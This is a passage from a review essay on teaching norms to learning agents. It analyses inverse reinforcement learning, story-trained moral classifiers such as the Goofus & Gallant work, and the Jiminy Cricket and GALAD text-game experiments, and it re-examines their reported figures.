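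The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the state contained enough information to follow the norm. It recorded whether the robot had given care on the previous step, so a robot that had acted correctly so far could continue to do so by obeying any new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. The failure more likely occurred because the learner's rewards depended only on states. In this simulation, the next state depends on the robot's action and on chance, but not on the present state. A reward based only on states therefore either makes the same action best everywhere or makes both actions equally good. A robot that always gives care, or never does, would be wrong about half the time, which matches the results. The example of the three rooms still holds, because its state doesn't record where the agent came from.

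Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, in which a program searches for a logical formula that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behaviour would. Such a formula can express the consent norm, but they concede that their program would take a long time to find it. Someone must also supply the program with the basic terms, such as "consent given". Other researchers have extended inverse reinforcement learning instead. Peschl (2021), for example, used it in a method that combines diverse human norms in a single policy. The dispute is therefore now about what a designer must add to the basic method.

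Even for norms that do not depend on the past, the agent has to make assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that many reward functions are usually compatible with the same policy. If a delivery is worth 10 points, a courier who goes round the vegetable bed reveals only that the penalty for trampling it is more than about 1.54, so penalties of 2 and 200 both fit the demonstration. Suppose that on a new board the straight walk still takes four steps but the detour takes sixteen. Going round returns 2.06, while trampling returns 5.49 under a penalty of 2. An agent that inferred that penalty will therefore walk through the vegetables, even though it copied the demonstrator perfectly on the old board.

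People also break norms that they endorse, through haste or carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer who tries to infer a person's preferences without knowing how rational that person is. A courier who tramples a vegetable bed may not care about the vegetables, or may care but have been careless. Watching the courier in more environments does not resolve the ambiguity, and neither does a preference for simple explanations. The observer needs assumptions about what people value that observation alone cannot provide.

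Demonstrations don't necessarily capture the importance of avoiding some actions, as Al Nahian and colleagues observe. A thousand recordings of couriers may contain nobody who opens the parcel, but they don't show whether opening it is forbidden, pointless or something nobody thought of. Restraint is informative when breaking the rule would have helped the demonstrator, as it would have helped the couriers who take the long way round. Li and colleagues mention inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which infers hidden constraints from the behavior of experts who obey them. But to treat a detour as evidence of a constraint, an observer has to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and people often behave well when they have little to gain by behaving badly.

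Demonstrations, then, reduce the number of violations an agent must commit, but they leave it with at least as much need for prior assumptions.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) are much more hopeful about trial and error. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence and generalisation, serve to maximise reward, so a powerful agent that learned from experience could acquire most or all of them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats their example of a squirrel that hides nuts and uses memory, perception, movement and social intelligence to reduce its hunger. The same reasoning extends to norms. An agent that depends on its neighbours loses a good deal by annoying them, so learning what they object to would raise its return.

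The four arguments do not refute this hypothesis. The hypothesis is about what an agent could learn in a sufficiently rich environment, while the arguments are about what agents can be expected to learn from a limited number of games with crude scores. A game without sanctions is a poor environment for learning norms. The need for assumptions does not refute the hypothesis either, because a neural network already has some built into its design, though they may not suit the norms in question.

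Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a single reward number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that agents should have several explicit objectives. They add that even where a single number produces intelligent behaviour, the risk of unsafe or unethical conduct makes it an unacceptable basis for artificial general intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the hypothesis more broadly, for social intelligence as well as for knowledge and learning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* also argues that one number cannot match the complexity of human rewards, but cautions that the alternatives are difficult to design. Separate rewards for task and norm would let an agent put the norm first, instead of breaking it whenever the task reward was high enough, but the agent would still need some way to know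 what the norm was.

Even if Silver and colleagues are right, an agent could still need prior knowledge of norms. Suppose a designer trained an agent by reward alone in thousands of communities, each with its own norms and visible sanctions. No fixed set of rules would work in all of them, so the agent would earn more reward if it learned to notice scoldings and infer rules from them. Although nobody would have built that skill in, the agent would enter the next community with knowledge of how norms work, acquired through violations in all the earlier ones, instead of starting from random weights.

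## Can a model trained on stories supply the missing knowledge?

Putting an agent through thousands of communities would be an inefficient way to teach it about norms. Parents teach children more efficiently by telling them stories about people who behave well and people who behave badly. In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that programmers can't list human values exhaustively, so a machine has to learn them, and that it might do so by reading stories. A Georgia Tech press release with the same title, also from 2016, announced their system, Quixote, which read stories to learn acceptable sequences of events.

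A sequence of events applies to a particular kind of activity. A robot may learn how to shop from a story about shopping, but not how to behave in a locker room. Instead of using sequences, Riedl and Harrison's next project, with Spencer Frazier and Md Sultan Al Nahian, trained a model to judge one action at a time, regardless of the activity.

### A comic strip with built-in labels

The training stories came from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Each strip contrasts two boys. Gallant does what a well-brought-up child should do, and Goofus does what he shouldn't. A sentence about Gallant counts as normative and a sentence about Goofus as non-normative, so the strip needs no annotators. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 such sentences for *Learning Norms from Stories*. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since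 a model could otherwise get every answer right by reading the name.

The researchers built their classifier on BERT and XLNet, two language models that had already learned from large amounts of text how English words are used, so the models only had to learn the difference between the two boys from the strip. The classifier gives a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" two raw scores, its confidence for and its confidence against, and either score can be positive or negative.

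The best version labelled 90.8 per cent of the strip's test sentences correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for people. The gap probably reflects familiarity with the strip, since a small classifier is unlikely to understand good manners better than people do. The classifier had studied hundreds of the strip's sentences and could pick up both what its writers consider good and bad conduct and how they phrase it.

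Frazier and colleagues proposed the classifier as a prior, something an agent could have before it began its task. Demonstrations of good behaviour are slow to collect, and people have to give them in the context of a specific task. A classifier needs training only once, and a designer can then attach it to a courier, a superhero or a post-office clerk without collecting demonstrations for each role. In their 2019 paper, they raised this as a possibility but did not test it on an agent.

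A prior learned from stories is useful only if it works on material unlike its training stories. Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots, and on a collection of science-fiction plots, but the published results conflict. Al Nahian and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that the classifier reached 83 and 85 per cent accuracy zero-shot. In the 2019 paper, however, the best accuracies that are zero-shot in the usual sense, with no further training, are 74.1 per cent on *Plotto* and 73.1 per cent on science fiction. The classifier reaches 83 to 87 per cent only after further training on labelled sentences from the new collections. The abstract of the conference version, *Learning Norms from Stories* (2020), uses the phrase "little to no additional training" for both cases.

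The difference can decide whether a penalty makes an agent honest. In the lamp game, a player can steal a lamp in four steps or earn the money and buy one in seven. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad conduct and is wrong 15 per cent of the time, any penalty between about 3.9 and 8.1 makes buying the lamp the best policy. If it is wrong 26 per cent of the time, no penalty can make the agent honest, because the honest route is longer and so draws more flags on average than the theft (1.57 against 1.42, after discounting).

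### Three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the idea on agents in 2021 and published a journal version of their paper in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. For the 2021 experiment, they built three text games with TextWorld, a game-making toolkit. They kept the games simple enough that an agent didn't have to learn to read. It could recognise its situation from the room's name and the objects in view, and chose from a list of commands.

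The classifier needed sentences, because a bare command such as "eat carrot" gives it little to judge. The researchers worried that writing the descriptions themselves might bias the result, so they hired 50 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read about a setting, a role and an action, and described how someone in that role would perform it. In the sample question, a shopper stands in a grocery aisle next to a bin of carrots. The sample answer, "He ate the carrot but it was gross," describes the taste but not whether he had paid for the carrot. The researchers kept three descriptions for each action, and the game picked one at random at every step.

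In Playground World, the agent is a child getting ready for a match. It has to collect its sports gear, put it on, join the team meeting and go out to the playground. Joining the meeting earns a large reward and the other stages earn small ones. The agent can also help or annoy its teammates, but neither affects the score. Al Nahian and colleagues meant this game to be the closest to the comic strip.

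Superhero World is further from the Goofus and Gallant stories, which never involve bank robbers. The agent has to find out about a robbery and then stop it, and the violent way of doing each step is shorter. It gets a small reward for each step and another of the same size at the end, and it fails if it goes to the wrong bank or lets the robbers escape.

In Clerk World, ten forms lie around a post office, and the agent earns a small reward for stamping each form that counts towards its task and a larger one for finishing. Customers and a coworker are present. Whenever the agent helps one of them or asks them something, a randomly chosen form stops earning a reward, though the agent can still stamp it. Kindness therefore reduces the reward the agent can earn, unlike in Playground World.

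All the agents had the same basic design, called advantage actor-critic. One neural network, the actor, gives each available command a raw preference, and the program converts these preferences into probabilities and draws a command. A second network, the critic, estimates how well things are likely to go from there, and the actor shifts towards commands that turn out better than the estimate. The baseline agent learned from the task reward alone. The other three used the classifier, in ways whose formulas appeared earlier:

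- GG-pos multiplied the task reward by the classifier's confidence that the action was normative.
- GG-mix multiplied the task reward by that confidence minus the confidence that the action was non-normative.
- GG-shaped left the reward alone and multiplied the actor's preference for each command by the same difference.

The researchers also tried including the classifier's output in the error that the network learns to reduce, but agents trained that way mostly failed to settle on a policy. They trained each of the four working agents five times in each game and averaged the results. Each run lasted 4,000 games in Playground World, 2,500 in Superhero World and 1,000 in Clerk World.

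### What the agents did

In Superhero World, the baseline agent learned to prefer the violent route. GG-pos and GG-mix took the longer, non-violent route almost every time and still earned the full task reward. GG-shaped favoured the non-violent route but did not take it consistently. This is the clearest success in the experiment. All the norms came from a children's comic, and nobody had shown the agents a peaceful arrest or written a rule against shooting.

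In Playground World, all four agents again learned to earn the full reward. About 40 per cent of the actions the researchers counted for GG-pos and GG-shaped were "normative" actions, which the task didn't require. The baseline learned to earn the reward without them.

The methods differed most in Clerk World. The baseline had the highest task score but, like GG-pos and GG-mix, helped almost nobody. Only GG-shaped helped often. Al Nahian and colleagues report that it was two to six times as normative as the other agents throughout training, but its task score was about 40 per cent of the best any agent achieved.

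GG-shaped probably lost some of that score for reasons other than acting more normatively. Its task reward fell late in training, and Al Nahian and colleagues note that its normative actions did not increase at the same time. The classifier may have discouraged the clerk from walking around, which it needed to do to find forms. On average, the classifier rated going north, south, east and west as more likely to violate norms than to fit them.

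The counting method also makes the results in Playground World and Clerk World hard to interpret. The researchers defined task actions as those needed for the shortest successful game, and normative actions as all others except those that lose the game. Taken literally, this definition counts annoying a teammate as normative, along with looking around the room, so an agent that teased people or dawdled would score well. The result from Superhero World is easier to trust because the researchers compared normative actions with non-normative ones, which they had to do because the shortest successful game there is the violent one.

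### What the classifier thought of each action

Al Nahian and colleagues also published the classifier's confidence for each of 36 actions, averaged over the workers' descriptions and rescaled. The last column here is the first number minus the second. GG-mix and GG-shaped do the same subtraction with the raw scores.

| Action | Fits the norms | Violates the norms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
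| Take off gear | 0.354 | 0.187 | +0.167 |
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | +0.163 |
| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | +0.148 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | +0.127 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | +0.122 |
| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | +0.110 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | +0.090 |
| Ask informant | 0.333 | 0.294 | +0.039 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | +0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | +0.015 |
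| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Some of these results are sensible. Helping teammates ranks near the top, and beating the informant is one of only five actions with a negative difference. But the other four are the compass directions, and going south ranks below beating the informant. Annoying teammates ranks above aiding a customer, and skipping the meeting ranks above attending it. Playground World was supposed to suit the classifier best, yet its scores there barely separate the good child from the bad one.

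The choice of measure changes some of these comparisons. In the first column alone, which corresponds to GG-pos, aiding someone scores higher than annoying teammates, and going south scores higher than the beating. Shooting the robbers still scores higher than persuading them to surrender. The table is a rough guide to what an agent experienced, because it averages over different descriptions, while the agents worked with raw scores for single sentences.

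Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the success in Superhero World. The informant's case is easy to explain if the game rewards the agent as soon as it gets the information, because GG-mix then turns the reward for a beating into a small penalty and keeps the reward for asking positive. But shooting the robbers is quicker than persuading them and has the higher average score, so a multiplied reward should have favoured it. Perhaps the reward arrived at some later command, such as calling the police, which has a difference of +0.109, or perhaps the raw scores ranked the two actions differently from the rescaled averages. The 2021 paper doesn't explain it. The agents certainly became less violent, but it isn't clear how much of that change came from the classifier's ability to tell shooting from persuasion.

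### The same act in other words

Al Nahian and colleagues knew that the classifier was sensitive to wording, and their third experiment measured the effect. They trained GG-mix separately on each of the three sets of descriptions instead of picking descriptions at random. In Superhero World, two sets produced an agent that strongly preferred non-violent actions. The third was the set, mentioned earlier, whose misjudged descriptions led to mixed conduct. The game, the rewards and the available actions were identical, so the wording alone changed how the superhero behaved.

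Random descriptions don't remove this problem, but they affect the agents differently. Suppose an action's three descriptions have norm scores of +1, +1 and −1. An agent that learns from multiplied rewards sees all three many times and learns to respond to their average, which is positive. GG-shaped uses the score at the moment of choice, so one time in three the description counts against the action, however long the agent has trained. This probably explains why GG-shaped was the least consistent of the three agents in Superhero World. Al Nahian and colleagues similarly attribute the inconsistency to descriptions that moved the same action up the ranking at one step and down at another.

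The researchers point out that people, too, can describe a decent act so that it seems indecent, or the reverse. But a person who read all three descriptions would usually realise they were about the same beating. The classifier classifies each sentence separately and has no record of what happened in the game, so it can't use the scene to correct a misleading phrase.

A designer could reduce the problem by collecting many descriptions of each action and giving the agent their average score. With the scores above, the average would mildly favour the action at every step. Averaging would not help with an action like going south, though, if most of its descriptions score badly.

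### Two problems with multiplication

As the lamp game showed, a multiplied reward gives no signal when the task reward is zero. This fits what happened in Clerk World, where GG-pos and GG-mix failed to help customers. Under Al Nahian and colleagues' formulas, the agent got no normative reward for helping. They suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the forms the agent lost, but that explanation would suit a reward that is added to the task reward.

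The same reasoning fails in Playground World. Helping a teammate earns nothing there either, so GG-pos had no more incentive to help than the baseline. Yet about 40 per cent of its counted actions were normative, the same share as for GG-shaped, which received a signal for every action.

One possible reason is that any harmless delay would raise the count. Another is that wasted steps in Playground World delay the reward but don't reduce it, so an agent has little incentive to drop them. Multiplying the rewards by the classifier's scores could have weakened that incentive further. If either explanation is right, GG-pos was slow rather than helpful. The researchers could have tested this by training another agent with the same scores shuffled at random among the actions. If that agent had also reached 40 per cent, the content of the norms would have played no part in the result.

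The other problem, with signs, affects GG-shaped because the actor's preferences can be negative. Suppose a clerk can help a customer or stamp a form, and the actor gives both a preference of −1. The usual conversion into probabilities raises e to the power of each preference and divides by the total, so each command has a 50 per cent chance. Now suppose the classifier gives helping a norm score of 2 and stamping a score of 0.5, which should make helping more likely. Multiplying each preference by its score gives −2 for helping and −0.5 for stamping, so the chance of helping drops to 18 per cent.

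If both preferences had started at +2 instead, the original chances would again have been 50 per cent each. After multiplication, the preferences would be 4 and 1, and the chance of helping would be 95 per cent. Only the gap between preferences affects the original probabilities, so two agents that behave identically before shaping can behave in opposite ways after it. Al Nahian and colleagues mention that a designer can adjust how much GG-shaped helps by scaling the classifier's output. Under this formula, scaling up the output strengthens the effect of shaping, whether that effect is to make helping more likely or less likely.

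GG-shaped did help customers in Clerk World, so the preferences may have been mostly positive, or training with the multiplication may have pushed them towards values that worked. The method guarantees neither. Adding the norm score to the preference would have been safer. In the example, addition raises the chance of helping to 82 per cent, whether the preferences start at −1 or at +2. The blend that Mujtaba and colleagues later used for trained agents also avoids the problem, because it combines probabilities, which are never negative.

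### What became of the comic strip

Al Nahian and colleagues cite work outside games that used the classifier to train GPT-2, an early text-generating language model, to produce less text about non-normative behaviour. The strip later became a published dataset. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) describes its sentences and 819 of its pictures, from strips published between 1995 and 2017.

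They trained a BERT classifier on 832 of the sentences, and it labelled 94 per cent of the other 555 correctly. A standard sentiment model, which judges whether a text's tone is positive or negative, labelled 62 per cent correctly. The researchers conclude that judging conduct is a different task from judging tone. The comparison is a little unfair because the sentiment model was not trained on the strip. Still, a score so close to chance suggests that unpleasant words alone are not enough to identify Goofus's misdeeds.

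Another of their results makes the 94 per cent harder to interpret. On the smaller set of sentences that came with pictures, the best text classifier was right only 73 per cent of the time, although it was trained on 655 sentences, not many fewer than the 832 used for the 94 per cent result. Adding the pictures raised this to 77 per cent. A test on roughly 160 sentences is imprecise, but not by 21 percentage points, and the somewhat smaller training set is unlikely to explain the rest. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues don't discuss the gap. Until someone explains it, a designer should not assume that a classifier trained on the strip will be right about 94 per cent of the time, even about the strip.

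Besides labelling each action good or bad, the 2025 paper identifies which principles it upholds or violates, such as being responsible or respecting traditions, from a list of 27 that the researchers drew up. Three crowd workers first chose principles for each picture. They often chose different principles for the same action, and their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, pick two principles for each action, and asked people to check a sample of 100. The checkers accepted at least one of the two principles 93 per cent of the time, but both only 61 per cent.

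A classifier trained on these labels identified the main principle correctly for about 53 per cent of actions, and one of the two principles for about 75 per cent. With a more accurate version, a designer could see whether an agent had lost points for rudeness or carelessness. The classifier in the 2021 games did not identify principles, which is partly why its low rating for going south is so hard to explain.

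Some conduct doesn't fit a single label. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues give the example of a boy who says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry." He was wrong to break the camera but right to admit it, and their classifier has trouble with such cases. An agent that has already broken a norm is in the same position as the boy, and a classifier that can't separate the apology from the damage may discourage both.

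The strip also limits which norms an agent can learn. Al Nahian and colleagues say it reflects the standards of Western society when the comics were drawn, and warn that some of those standards may no longer be normative. In principle, a designer could adapt the agent to another society by using a classifier trained on that society's stories. Suitable collections are uncommon, as the researchers admit, and none will include an arbitrary norm that a community adopted last month. The classifier also can't learn from a scolding. It encodes some of what norms require but nothing about how norms work, so it classifies a sentence the same way whatever the people around the agent do.

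Twenty years of a monthly strip is very little text by the standards of machine learning. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues defend using it by arguing that its writers designed each strip to teach children one lesson, whereas larger collections often come from internet forums, which have their own biases, or from non-expert crowd workers. The weak scores in the three games suggest that careful writing did not make up for narrow coverage. Nothing in the strip resembled a bank robbery, and the classifier did poorly even on the playground.

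## Does borrowed moral knowledge work in full-length adventure games?

Al Nahian and colleagues' three text games had only 12 locations in all, and the researchers had written the moral choices into them. Hendrycks and colleagues' benchmark, Jiminy Cricket, is much larger. It consists of 25 Infocom adventures that they labelled, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total. Each game takes a person several hours to finish.

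Each label the students added to the games' source code records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and trespassing is a 1. A failed attempt is usually rated one lower. In Li and colleagues' example from Zork I, the player is up a tree with a bird's nest that holds a jewelled egg. Dropping the nest earns no points and is labelled "bad for others, severity 1".

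Hendrycks and colleagues used these labels only for evaluation, because nobody could supply such detailed feedback in a realistic setting. An agent has to get its moral knowledge from somewhere else, and the labels measure how much of that knowledge it acts on.

Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so the researchers started them at five places in each game, after 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of an expert's walkthrough. This more than tripled the number of different labelled events an ordinary agent met. Each attempt lasted at most 100 actions. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned, and immorality is the total severity of its bad acts towards others. On this scale, three trespasses count as much as one murder. The researchers note that others might weight murder 100 times as heavily as theft.

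### Banning commands with a borrowed classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues' policy shaping used RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on a dataset of everyday moral judgements called ETHICS, to assess commands. They set the threshold for banning a command so that RoBERTa flagged 10 per cent of the harmless commands in a sample from the games. They needed the labels to identify the harmless commands, so the labels played a small part in setting up the agent, although they were meant only for evaluation.

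| Agent | Immorality per attempt | Completion (%) | Immorality per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| Trained on the game's score alone | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Reward shaping, RoBERTa as judge | 2.15 | 3.68 | 0.58 |
| Policy shaping, RoBERTa as judge | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Reward shaping, perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64 | 0.35 |
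| Policy shaping, perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

Policy shaping with RoBERTa reduced immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, a fall of 39 per cent, and completion hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues report a fall of 64 per cent in the paper's text, probably because they divided the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65 per cent.

The text also reports that immorality fell in 23 games, but the results for individual games show 22. Immorality rose in Cutthroats, Seastalker and Zork II. More than half of the average improvement comes from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter. The borrowed classifier helped in most games, but usually by less than the average improvement.

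RoBERTa was weak at judging morality. It answered 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly on a hard test of everyday morality. When the researchers compared immoral commands from the games with harmless ones, it gave the immoral command the higher score 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

A perfect judge, which used the benchmark's own labels, reduced immorality by 96 per cent. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the remaining 0.13 comes from situations that the agent couldn't avoid. In *Patronus*, a later study from TU Delft, Sagar explains that the perfect judge used the labels of the states that the commands would lead to, while RoBERTa judged only the wording of the commands. Some of the difference between 1.90 and 0.13 therefore comes from the perfect judge's foresight, and a better sentence classifier could not remove all of it.

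Reward shaping did worse than policy shaping with either judge. With RoBERTa as judge, the two were fairly close, at 2.15 for reward shaping and 1.90 for policy shaping, but with a perfect judge, reward shaping left almost ten times as much immorality. The researchers report results for only one penalty, 0.5, and a larger one might have narrowed the difference.

The choice of moral knowledge also affects which harms an agent avoids. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second classifier, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is. Total immorality was higher than with the first classifier, at 2.44, but immorality from the most severe acts, such as killing and torture, was 26 per cent lower, at 0.040 instead of 0.054. The paper gives 34 per cent, probably because of the same division error.

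### Violations during training

An agent that behaves well by the end of training may have done much harm earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore plotted immorality scores throughout training, and the agent with policy shaping had a lower score than the ordinary agent at every step.

The published results include only the curve, not a total, but the set-up allows a rough estimate. Each agent trained for 15,000 steps in eight copies of the game at once, which makes 120,000 actions, or at least 1,200 attempts, from each starting point. If the final rates had applied throughout, the ordinary agent would have accumulated about 3,760 points of immorality per starting point, and the shaped agent about 2,280, equivalent to 1,140 thefts. With a perfect judge, the shaped agent would still have accumulated about 160 points.

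Borrowed knowledge therefore makes trial and error less harmful, but with a judge as weak as RoBERTa, training still isn't safe enough to do among real people.

### Changing which commands the agent is offered

Policy shaping requires judging every proposed command at every step, which is very slow with a large judge. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, wanted to use a judge called Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, such as that killing a bear is wrong. Its training data included the part of ETHICS that RoBERTa was trained on and four other collections.

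They solved the problem of speed by consulting Delphi only before the agent began to play. Their agent is called GALAD, short for Game-value Alignment through Action Distillation. Like the agent in the previous experiments, it chooses from commands that a small language model proposes, in this case one with 117 million parameters. The small model learns from records of other games. For each recorded scene, training makes the command that the player typed more probable. GALAD reduces the influence of a recorded command when Delphi considers it bad:

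weight of the example = λ × (1 − P(bad))

Here P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad in that scene, and λ is a constant. Suppose two recorded players are in a neighbour's house, where one steals the lamp and the other leaves. If Delphi gives the theft a P(bad) of 0.9 and leaving 0.1, the theft counts one-ninth as much as leaving in training, and the small model becomes much more likely to propose leaving.

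After that, the agent learns from the game's score alone, with no penalty for harmful commands and no ban on them. This resembles removing harmful commands from the agent's options, except that they only become rarer. They have to be quite rare before this makes a difference, because the small model draws 40 commands at each step. If the draws are independent, a command with a 10 per cent chance on each draw appears on nearly 99 per cent of the lists, and one with a 1 per cent chance still appears on about a third.

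Unlike RoBERTa, Delphi receives the scene as well as the command, so it can in principle distinguish between taking a lamp from a neighbour's house and taking one from the player's own cellar.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested GALAD at five starting points in 25 games and ran each experiment five times. All but one of the games were the same as before. Their measure of harm counts each harmful act once, whatever its severity, and includes harm to the player, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table.

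| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) | Harm per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game's score alone | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| Policy shaping with RoBERTa | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| The same, with GALAD's extra game records | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with Delphi's verdicts reversed | 2.20 | 3.49 | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
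| GALAD plus reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus a perfect judge | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

According to the paper's abstract, GALAD reduced the frequency of harmful behaviour by 25 per cent. This is the fall in harm per point of completion, from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm itself fell by 15 per cent, from 1.48 to 1.26, and the rest of the improvement comes from dividing by a slightly higher completion rate. The claimed 4 per cent gain in task performance is also relative, and corresponds to a rise in completion of 0.14 of a percentage point over the best earlier agent.

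GALAD did less harm than policy shaping on average, but three games (Suspended, Deadline and Zork I) account for almost the whole difference. It did less harm in 12 games, more in 12 and the same amount in one. GALAD may suit some games much better than others, but these results don't show that it is generally safer than policy shaping.

Other comparisons are more favourable to GALAD. It did 42 per cent less harm than a policy-shaping agent whose small model had learned from the same game records. The small model in the original policy-shaping agent had learned from fewer records. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues added the extra ones, that agent's harm rose by 46 per cent, from 1.48 to 2.16. They attribute the rise to a bias towards harmful behaviour in the records. The small model may also have become better at proposing commands that the game accepts, so that more of the harmful ones took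 effect.

The cleanest test reverses Delphi's verdicts, so that the small model learns to favour commands that Delphi rates as bad. With everything else unchanged, harm rises from 1.26 to 2.20, so Delphi's judgements clearly influenced what the agent did. Oddly, the reversed agent was no more harmful than the ordinary agent, which had no moral training but also had fewer game records. The researchers didn't test an agent with all the records and no moral judge, which would have shown how much harm GALAD prevents.

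The reversed agent also completed slightly less than GALAD. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that kindness is sometimes necessary for progress in these games. This is plausible, but the difference is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the reversed agent still completed slightly more than the original policy-shaping agent.

Adding policy or reward shaping to GALAD did not reduce harm further, and reward shaping cut completion by a third. The researchers argue that an agent struggles to learn to win and to behave well at the same time, so it is easier to restrict its options first. However, the added shaping used a smaller version of Delphi, so weaker moral judgments may explain part of the result.

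### What an agent can show in 4 per cent of a game

None of these agents earned even 4 per cent of the available points on average, and much of their play has little purpose. Ammanabrolu and colleagues published randomly selected examples of GALAD's beneficial behaviour. In one, set in a university kitchen in The Lurking Horror, the agent repeatedly tries to put a packet of snacks into a closed microwave oven and at one point tries to climb in itself. The benchmark scored this episode as mildly good for the player.

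Most of the harm these agents do is also aimless. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, an agent that chose actions at random had an immorality of 2.75, and training on the score raised this only to 3.13. The shaped agent earned 3.64 per cent of the points with an immorality of 1.90. Expert walkthroughs have an immorality of 0.14 per percentage point of completion, which would come to about 0.5 for the same progress. If immoral acts are spread evenly through a game, nearly three-quarters of the shaped agent's immorality had nothing to do with making progress.

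Policy shaping therefore mainly removed harm that the agent could avoid without losing points, such as insulting a butler when the insult earned nothing. The finding that good behaviour lowers performance by almost nothing may not hold for a stronger player, who would more often meet immoral acts that a game rewards. In the walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of all rewarded actions were immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the shaped agent does less harm only because it gets less done. They compared it with an ordinary agent stopped after fewer actions, and the shaped agent still did less harm for the same progress. They also found that agents earn most of their points early in an attempt, while immorality builds up at a nearly constant rate. An agent that is stuck goes on doing harm, so stopping it sooner would reduce its harm per point.

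Li and colleagues provide some evidence that behaving well can lower an agent's score. They compared an agent that learned only from the score with one that also had a budget for violations, as described earlier. The second agent trained an additional network to predict the violations that would follow an action, including those several steps later. In Zork I and Witness, the agent without a budget could reach a higher score but committed more violations. In Suspect, the two agents scored about the same, and the one with a budget behaved better. The results are curves from three runs per game, so they are only suggestive.

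The agent with a budget learned from the benchmark's own labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether borrowed judgements would work as well. Li and colleagues also let the program tune how quickly the penalty adjusts. This lowered immorality in Witness with an initial penalty of either 5 or 10, but in Moonmist it worked well only with an initial penalty of 10.

Weak play also limits more recent work on the same games. *Persona Dynamics* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced the moral classifier with one that recognises personality traits, and raised or lowered the Q-values of commands that fitted a trait. In 10 of the 25 games, the agents scored no points in over 90 per cent of attempts. In the other 15, the average score was 5.6 without a personality, 6.5 for agents shaped to be curious and open to experience, and 4.4 for agents shaped to be the opposite. Shaping for agreeableness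 made little difference, with average scores of 5.8 for highly agreeable agents and 5.4 for disagreeable ones. These agents apparently need to explore more before agreeableness has much effect on their scores.

Stronger players could provide a better test. *TextQuests* (2025) uses the same game files and moral annotations in a benchmark for large language models.

### Whose morality do the labels represent?

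Hendrycks and colleagues' students labelled an event if any of five traditions would treat it as morally important: jurisprudence, deontology, virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. The resulting list is broad, and includes burning money and killing a small plant as well as torture. To check consistency, two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three games. They agreed on the general category every time and on the severity 95 per cent of the time. This shows that people given the scheme could apply it consistently, but not that other people would agree with the labels.

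Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested that by showing each of 210 labelled moments from the games, with the 15 turns before it, to five crowdworkers. The workers considered 81 per cent of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, and on both that and whom it affected 50 per cent of the time. They matched the complete label, including severity, only 24 per cent of the time.

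The workers and the students disagreed partly because they answered different questions. The students judged each act by itself, so breaking into a house always counted as bad, whereas the workers could see why the player had done it. They may also have disagreed about whether some moments raised a moral question at all. If the 67 per cent is a share of all the moments, the workers agreed with the label in about 83 per cent of the cases they considered morally significant.

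The workers didn't agree very well with one another either. Two workers gave overlapping answers about good and bad 83 per cent of the time, but their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For complete labels it was 0.17. There may be no single set of severities that most people would accept, however carefully the students worked.

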